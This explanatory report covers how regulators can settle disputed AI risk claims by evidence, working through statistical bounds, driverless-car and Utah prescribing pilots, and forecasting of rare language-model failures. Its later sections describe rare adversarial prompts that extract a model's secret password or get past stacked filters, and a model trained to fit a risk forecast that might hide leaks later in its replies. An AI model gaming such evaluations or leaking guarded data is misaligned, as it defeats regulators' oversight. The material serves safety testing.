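# How regulators can settle disputed AI risk claims by evidence when harm is rare, slow or catastrophic

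## Why disputes about AI risk are hard to settle by waiting for outcomes

Governments regulate most dangerous products by evidence. Drug companies run clinical trials, airlines report accidents, and an agency uses the results to decide whether the product may stay in use. Artificial intelligence (AI) is coming under similar oversight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, lists loss of human control over AI among the risks that developers must assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies relevant to this risk. They judged the evidence good enough to call loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. A regulator with evidence of that quality still has to reach a verdict, which is a formal finding on a risk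 claim based on stated evidence.

### One harm, many probabilities

One such dispute reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported this alongside older estimates, including a 10–20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (Scribner, 2026) included a wider range, from the 99.99% given by AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy to the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer, that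 such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) told readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030 at all.

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Marcus was denying extinction by 2030 and Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, so both could be right. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Small changes in wording can also change forecasts greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which researchers' median dates for the arrival of highly capable AI differed by more than 69 years, depending on whether the question was about the "full automation of labor" or about AI able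 to do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers, all in the same words, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Professional-grade forecasters, as a group, give much lower figures than worried experts do. Kauk then put the same question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their answers varied much less, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. As Kauk acknowledges, this agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models have probably absorbed published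 expert surveys in training.

Waiting ten years to see whether AI causes extinction would give a regulator little usable evidence for deciding between Hubinger and a skeptic. Suppose the regulator starts by giving equal odds to two views, one that puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and one that puts it at one in 1,000. Extinction would settle the dispute, but no regulator would be left to use the result. Survival would have had a 90% chance under the first view and a 99.9% chance under the second, so if everyone is still alive in 2036, the regulator should give the skeptic's view a probability of about 53%, up from 50%.

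Tests of today's models do not settle the dispute either. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported, but worried about what they might develop into. Marcus accepts that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but he doubts that one would try to take over any time soon. He also doubts that such an attempt would kill everyone. Both men would therefore expect a test of a current model to end without catastrophe, and that result would give neither a reason to change his view.

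### Test and commitment

Disagreement this wide does not always persist. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). This settled the survey's question about fourteen years early, because the question had a named target and a deadline, and mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof.

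Settling a claim by test means that, before anyone collects data, the two sides agree on what to measure, who will measure it, and which results would count for or against the claim. The alternative is to settle it by commitment, in which a person picks a side and holds to it regardless of the results.

People easily stay committed to their views when nobody has agreed beforehand what a result would mean, as the same run of AI proofs shows. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, had predicted that summer that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and someone who shares that view will see the Navier–Stokes result as confirming it. Klainerman, also a mathematician, accepts that many of the proofs are correct but denies that they justify the prediction, because he thinks the creative core of mathematics lies in new concepts. Both readings can be defended. If the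 two sides had agreed in advance on what an AI would have to do to count as inventing a concept, the evidence could have shown one of them to be wrong.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* argues that people who quote probabilities of extinction from AI have no framework from which to derive them. Hinton, who offers such a figure, told CNN that anyone doing so is "really just making a wild guess". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes reading layers of argument, reply and counter-reply from both sides, and remains too uncertain to recommend a position. A regulator who is just as uncertain still has to choose between licensing, restricting and not intervening, and needs grounds that the losing side has some reason to accept.

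### From a worry to a testable claim

A regulator can use a risk claim only if it states how likely or how severe a harm from an AI system is, specifically enough that some observation would count against it. Most public statements about AI are not that specific. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that the term "AI" is too imprecise to name a hazard. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of the hazard (the chance that the dangerous thing happens), the exposure (the value of what it could harm) and the vulnerability (how badly the exposed thing would suffer). Someone who cannot say what the hazard is cannot use the formula to calculate the risk.

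An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. Before a regulator can test the claim "AI agents are dangerous", it has to specify five things.

- The system: one named coding agent, in one version, with permission to change files on a company's servers. A result for this version may not hold for the next.
- The harm: the agent permanently deletes customer data that nobody asked it to delete. Two inspectors looking at the same server should agree on whether this happened.
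- The rate: more than one task in 1,000. Without a number, a single accident proves the claim and no amount of safe use disproves it.
- The period: the first six months after release. Otherwise a defender of the claim can always reply that the harm is still to come.
- The operating conditions, meaning the mix of users, tasks and surroundings that the system meets in real use. Here that could be the tasks paying customers assign, with whatever backups and human checks those customers normally have.

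The claim is now that this version of the agent will permanently delete data without instruction in more than one in 1,000 tasks in ordinary customer use during its first six months, which is specific enough that either side can be wrong.

The operating conditions are usually the hardest part to get right. Uuk and colleagues graded each study in their review on how well its findings would carry over to real deployment, and gave none a high grade. A test in an artificial setting may provide evidence for a similar claim instead of the one in dispute.

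Making the claim about deleted data precise also made it much narrower than the worry it started from, and a person who fears extinction will not feel that it addresses that fear. Hubinger's statement specifies a harm and a period, but its 10% is the probability of a single event, so nobody can check it by counting how often the event happens. The system does not exist yet, and nobody knows the conditions under which it would operate.

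### How a test can go wrong

A second difficulty is that even a well-formed claim can be tested only on a sample of cases. Suppose a regulator gives the coding agent 100 realistic tasks and fails it if it makes a single wrongful deletion.

The agent completes all 100 tasks without a deletion, but an agent that deletes data in 3% of tasks would also get through 100 tasks cleanly about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A higher failure rate would make a clean result even rarer. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. Here it is about 3% at 95% confidence. At this confidence level, a regulator who set many bounds this way would set one too low in at most about one case in twenty. The 3% bound is 30 times the limit in the claim, so the test has not shown that the agent is safe enough.

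A regulator can miss a danger that is present (a missed harm) or find one that is absent (a false alarm). Suppose the regulator tests an agent on 100 tasks and rejects it if it deletes data in any of them. If the agent deletes data in 1% of tasks, ten times the limit, there is about a 37% chance that the test shows no deletions and the regulator passes a dangerous product. The test's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, is therefore about 63% at this deletion rate. If the agent deletes data in only one task in 2,000, which is within the limit, there is still about a 5% chance that a deletion occurs during the test and the regulator rejects a good product.

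The regulator could instead fail the agent only after two deletions. The false alarm rate would drop from about 5% to roughly 0.1%, but the chance of missing the dangerous agent would double from 37% to 74%. With a fixed number of tasks, a regulator can mostly only reduce one error by increasing the other. Running more tasks reduces both, if there are tests to run and enough time to run them.

### Rare, slow and irreversible harms

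Societies have learned to live with most technologies by trial and error. People use a technology, count its failures and fix it. This works when failures are common enough to count, appear soon enough to act on and leave people able to make repairs. Many disputed AI harms fail at least one of these conditions.

The first obstacle is that rare harms produce too few events to estimate their rate reliably. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to the summer of 2000 without a fatal crash, and on that record it looked as safe as any aircraft flying. In July 2000 one crashed near Paris. Because the fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, this single accident gave it one of the worst fatal crash rates per flight of any jet airliner. The aircraft had not changed overnight, but with at most one crash to count, its true crash rate was highly uncertain both before and after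 the accident.

Delay causes a different problem, because the product may be gone before the evidence arrives. DePuy, a maker of joint implants, began selling a new metal hip in 2003 and recalled it in 2010, after the patient registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed a repeat operation within five years. Surgeons had fitted about 93,000 by then. AI systems are replaced much faster than hip implants. Of the 241 models that Kauk questioned in November 2026, about half had come out since early March that year. The review by Uuk and colleagues covers systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as already a generation behind. A five-year study of any current model would probably report on a model that hardly anyone still used.

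Irreversible harm is the worst of the three for a regulator, because the observation that would settle the dispute is the disaster itself. In 1935, scientists working for Australian sugar growers released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across the north of the country, and nobody has managed to remove them. A small field trial would not have been much safer, because even a few toads can breed and spread. Some AI questions pose a similar problem. Testing whether a model can copy itself across the open internet and stay there requires letting it try. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may be unable to gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous capabilities. In such cases, they conclude, a lack of evidence reflects the limits of testing and does not show that the capability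 is absent. They add that after the most severe incidents, people may be unable to detect what happened, trace it to a cause or recover from it.

The claim about deleted data has none of these problems, because a tester can run thousands of tasks on dummy files within days and restore the files afterwards. The claim about extinction has all three, which is a large part of why the September 2026 argument made no progress.

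### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

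Waiting too long to regulate amounts to missing a harm. Acting too early, however, does not always mean responding to a false alarm. A government may correctly identify a danger and then lock in a rule that does nothing about it. To avoid that mistake, regulators need evidence about the remedy, not only about the danger.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. No one had shown that the danger was real, but the companies treated the failure to exclude it as reason enough to act. How much evidence governments should demand before they intervene is itself disputed, but Uuk and colleagues warn against requiring the same standard of evidence for every risk. Loss of control involves a longer and more complicated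 chain of causes than a faulty product does, so the evidence for it will tend to look less mature even where the danger is comparable. A regulator who requires equally good evidence for every risk will therefore tend to act last on the harms that are hardest to study.

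## How many clean trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

The coding agent's 100 clean tasks gave an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate. The same calculation works for any number of trials, so a regulator can work out before testing how low a bound a clean record would give.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the result of one trial has no influence on the next. It then has a 1 − p chance of getting through one trial, and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n trials in a row. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

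(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies only to a record with no failures. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7. A regulator who wants 99% confidence from a clean record has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

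| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Daily failures this still allows, at a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% (1 in 33) | 30 million |
| 500 | 0.6% (1 in 167) | 6 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day if it failed once in a million requests. A million clean trials would not rule out this failure rate, since a system that fails once in a million has a 37% chance of passing all of them. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about 3 million clean trials. The service handles that many requests in under five minutes, so ordinary use could produce evidence far faster than laboratory testing. But failures in ordinary use affect customers, and a request counts as a clean trial only if somebody checks the answer.

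### What Utah's prescribing pilot can show

Checking is slow when a doctor has to do it. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

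Here, a failure is a prescription the system issues that a careful physician would have refused as unsafe. The table below shows, for three failure rates, the chance that a system would reach each stage with no failures. A clean record rules out a failure rate at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. The last row assumes, for illustration, that physicians check 50 prescriptions a week for forty weeks.

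| Clean reviews | Upper bound | Unsafe 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | almost zero | 8% | 78% |

A clean record over the first 100 patients rules out only rates of unsafe decisions above about one in 33. After 500 patients, it rules out a rate of one in 100 but not one in 200. Even a year of clean weekly samples would not quite rule out one in 1,000. To rule out one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 decisions, which would take more than eleven years at 50 a week.

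A prescription counts as a clean trial only if someone has reviewed it and found it safe. 100,000 prescriptions without a complaint would not be 100,000 clean trials, because a patient may not know that a prescription was wrong. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of unsafe decisions, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe decisions after 500 clean reviews rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

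For acne creams this may be good enough, since most mistakes are minor and the patient can stop the treatment. It is less reassuring for an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If the first 250 contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. In reply, DOPL and OAIP (2026), Utah's licensing division and AI policy office, described such agreements as controlled tests of safety and governance practices. A test of 250 cases can catch a system that is often wrong, but it would probably miss one that makes a dangerous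 mistake once in several thousand renewals.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries set failure limits far too low for reviewers to check by testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the aviation standard for safety-critical functions such as flight control, which may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. One flight computer would have to run for about 340,000 years, or a thousand of them for 340 years.

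Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, published the classic statements of this limit in 1993. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues, including Strigini, summarize the conclusion that some systems need "ultra-high reliability", a level so high that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can establish it alone. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it only even odds of running for another t hours without failing.

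Redundancy could shorten testing if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only when all three fail in the same hour. With independent failures, the combined rate would be one in a billion, and testing each program to the one-in-1,000 level would take only 3,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates. An AI developer who puts several safeguards around a model has the same difficulty, because a prompt that gets past the first filter may well be the kind that gets past the second.

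Aviation engineers do not rely on testing alone to guard against rare software failures. They also trace every requirement through to the code and check that the program does what they intended. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way, although that record depends on attributing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to errors in the software's requirements. Nobody can check a neural network this way, because its behavior depends on a vast number of learned weights instead of readable instructions. AI regulators therefore have to rely more on testing than aviation regulators do.

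Driverless cars don't need to be as reliable as aircraft, but showing that they are safe enough by driving them would still take years. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do at least as well. By the rule of three, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with some deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years for the same fleet. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had covered a little more than 20 million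 autonomous miles on public roads.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

Kalra and Paddock counted only miles driven. A manufacturer usually knows more than that about a car before it reaches the road, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that knowledge without overstating it.

In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, "95% confidence" describes the reliability of the test, not the probability that the cars are safe enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor must start with a prior, a belief about how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results. When the data contain few or no failures, the choice of prior largely determines the result. An assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

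Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor to justify much less. In their main example, the assessor starts with two beliefs. The first is a 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets its engineering goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The second is that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, because tires burst and engines fail however good the software is. The 90% might come from simulations, the history of similar systems, or checks on a simple backup system that stops the car and uses no machine learning.

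Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. For a clean record, this worst case puts the whole 90% exactly on the engineering goal, the highest death rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car there is not safe enough, but only barely, so it has a better chance of a clean record than any other unsafe car. Write ε for the goal, p for the human death rate and θ for the initial confidence. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

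θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal and wants 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. To get there, the clean record has to be about 2.1 times as likely from a car that meets the goal as from one at the human rate. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the record has to be 171 times as likely, which takes 476 million miles.

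This is useful when a developer and a skeptic disagree. They will not agree that 69 million miles are enough, but both should accept 476 million. The required mileage grows slowly as doubt increases. For a skeptic who initially gives the engineering goal a 1% chance, the same formula gives about 700 million miles. For a failure as well defined as a fatal crash, a regulator could adopt the skeptic's number, though that number would not persuade someone who gives the goal no chance.

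The conservative method's worst case puts every good car exactly at the goal, so no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal. Deaths also greatly increase the mileage required. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence and wants to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after a fleet has had 43 deaths. The conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the classical calculation.

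A prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find a different worst-case prior when the question is the chance that software gets through its next m uses without failing. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst-case prior for the wrong claim gets an overly optimistic result. So a regulator has to specify the exact claim before choosing the prior.

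For general-purpose AI models, the initial confidence is the hardest part to justify. Engineers may be able to verify a car's emergency stop by conventional methods, but it is much less clear what would justify starting out 90% confident that a large language model almost never helps with a dangerous request. That is often the claim in dispute.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but in tests of AI systems they often are not. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios and rephrases each one 25 times to get 500 prompts. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, 500 clean results count as only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14% instead of 0.6%.

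*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor is unsure whether the tests are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that a test fails if the one before it failed. The tests are independent if these are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the first, so a million passes carry no more information than one.

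The worst-case prior puts the assessor's doubt about independence on this extreme, with a failure rate right at the limit. Such a system will almost always produce a clean record, however long the test runs. But a good system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row and almost no chance of passing a million. As the clean record grows, good performance becomes a less likely explanation, and the assessor has more reason to suspect the test. The cases may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may be missing failures.

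An example calculated with their formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, has a 1% suspicion that the test results are correlated, and wants to show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The assessor's confidence in that claim rises to about 97.5% after 50,000 clean tests, but falls to 79% after 300,000 and below 1% after a million.

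A few failures can make higher confidence possible. If the system fails once during a long run of passes, it is clearly not all-or-nothing, and the checker can detect a failure. That rules out the extreme explanation, and with enough further passes confidence can approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. A clean record can therefore support less confidence than a record with some failures. Salako and Zhao describe an exception for software that might contain no faults at all, such as a very simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, where a clean record never lowers confidence. They do not extend the exception to driverless cars, whose machine-learning software nobody can expect to be free of faults.

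Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In another of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent gets a 99% upper bound of about one failure in 21,000 uses. An assessor with a 0.35% doubt about independence gets a bound of one failure in ten uses.

A regulator can use this calculation to decide where to spend money, even though its worst-case prior is deliberately pessimistic and it may seem absurd to treat a million passes as bad news. Planting known failures among the test cases costs far less than running another million trials, and it directly tests whether the checker misses failures.

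Records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records failures but not their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic. The same would be true in Utah if the records showed only that a physician had disagreed with the AI, since refusing a suitable patient and prescribing to an unsuitable one are very different mistakes.

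### Different conditions and new versions

The rule of three also requires the tester to draw trials at random from the system's operating conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match Germany's mix.

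Weighting cannot help with situations that never came up in the test. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone in a medical emergency, a random sample of 1,000 requests will probably contain none. If it contains none, a clean record gives no information about how the system treats these people. Small differences in wording can also matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt's format that didn't alter its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

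The upper bound applies to the failure rate on randomly chosen requests, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. If one prompt in 10 million gets a model to give dangerous instructions, a test of 3 million random prompts will probably miss it. An attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it with others.

Updates also weaken the evidence. Zhao and colleagues take a car with 69 million clean miles, just enough for 95% confidence in their example, and suppose that its maker updates the software or moves the car to another city. If the assessor is certain that the death rate will be no higher, all of the old miles still count. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million more, well over twice what the original car needed. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the original car met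 a very strict goal, but has only a weaker assurance that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

Few versions of an AI model stay in use long enough to build up a long record. Staged release partly addresses this problem. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a driverless car's deployment to a conservative estimate of how long the fleet will run without failure. The developer limits exposure early on, and the estimate improves as the cars operate safely. Utah's three stages follow the same idea but don't use statistical estimates.

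### Fixing the acceptable failure rate first

A regulator cannot tell whether an upper bound is low enough without a limit to compare it with. Levy and Perl propose that, before any testing, a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system has to meet it. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects a decision to tolerate some accidents in exchange for mobility. Engineers cannot work out the acceptable probability themselves, because it depends on how much risk society is willing to accept.

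In the second stage, a tester samples the system's behavior and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. Others can repeat the test and show that a certificate was wrong. The system needs a new certificate after a significant update or a change in how people use it.

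The first stage looks sounder than the second. RoMA, the statistical tool Levy and Perl recommend, makes small random changes to an input and records the score the network gives its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer. This method extrapolates from common results to rare ones, and its guarantee fails if the scores do not follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often do not when a tester adds typing errors to a language model's prompts. In small networks where researchers could calculate the exact failure rate, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it. That accuracy is useful for a failure rate of several percent, but it is little help in distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion.

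Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic braking system with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To control sampling error, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the true average. They point out that a developer can use it to calculate the required sample size in advance. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires more than two quintillion samples (2 × 10^18). Even the 99% version of the rule of three, which allows no failures, would require 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

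A more basic objection is that regulators have no limit to certify against. Levy and Perl themselves report that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST both call for developers to manage risk, but neither sets a numerical limit. Aviation experts deliberated for decades before settling on one in a billion. Many of the areas where AI is now taking over decisions have no accident record to start from and no agreement about what failure rate people would accept.

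Choosing a maximum failure rate would be useful even without new statistical tools, because it determines how much testing a product needs. If Utah decided that at most one acne prescription in 1,000 may be unsafe, physicians would have to complete 3,000 clean reviews before stepping back, six times the 500 in the current plan. The state could then pay for the extra reviews or openly accept a higher rate.

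## Estimating catastrophes that have never been observed

Ruling out a failure that happens once in a billion requests takes about 3 billion trials without a failure, and a catastrophe that can happen only once allows no trials. In these cases, engineers use a model to calculate the chance of the rare event from things they can measure. They may extend a trend from milder cases, or multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster. Both methods depend on assumptions that engineers can only partly check against the available data.

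### Extrapolating from near failures

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester who asks once and gets a safe answer cannot tell whether the model was close to giving a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Anthropic, measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws out a bad response. A query that draws out a bad response once in a thousand attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both usually get a safe answer on the first try, but the one-in-a-thousand query is a much clearer warning.

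The method then predicts how high the worst elicitation probability will be when the model faces many more queries. It relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

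ψ = −log(−log p)

If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises, at least among the highest scores. The forecaster fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to estimate the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as the number of queries rises tenfold. A straight line in ψ means that it falls by a quarter of its current value with every further tenfold increase, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the bad response about once in 2,400 attempts. If the line held up to a billion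 queries, the worst query would produce it about once in 12 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000.

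The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, the kind of error that leads a regulator to miss a harm. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

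Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that in a single pass. A model that gave the same dangerous information in other words would have looked safe. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They never checked a forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so forecasts from thousands of queries to billions are unverified.

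### When the worst queries are a different kind

The forecast needs a straight tail and a test that includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked it on real messages that users had sent to chatbots and a filter had marked as toxic. They estimated the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 more was too low by a factor of about 60.

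They also built an example of how this can happen, in which a model holds a secret password and most prompts that try to extract it are only moderately effective. About one prompt in 300 contains text that an algorithm has optimized to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the test results then usually describes only the ordinary prompts. If a model's behavior on common inputs reveals little about its behavior on rare ones, better statistics cannot help a forecaster who has seen only the common ones.

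Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model to minimize the forecast's error, so that its failures follow the line. In their two main experiments this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, and the worst failures also became less severe. But training a model to look good on a risk score may make the score less informative. For instance, the model could stop revealing the password in the first word of its reply and reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements that the training never used. A regulator would want to choose those measurements and keep them from the developer.

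### Sampling where failures are likely

Directly measuring a small probability that a model will respond harmfully to a request takes many attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one attempt per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%.

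Researchers have used importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful responses. They adjust the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect responses from this altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

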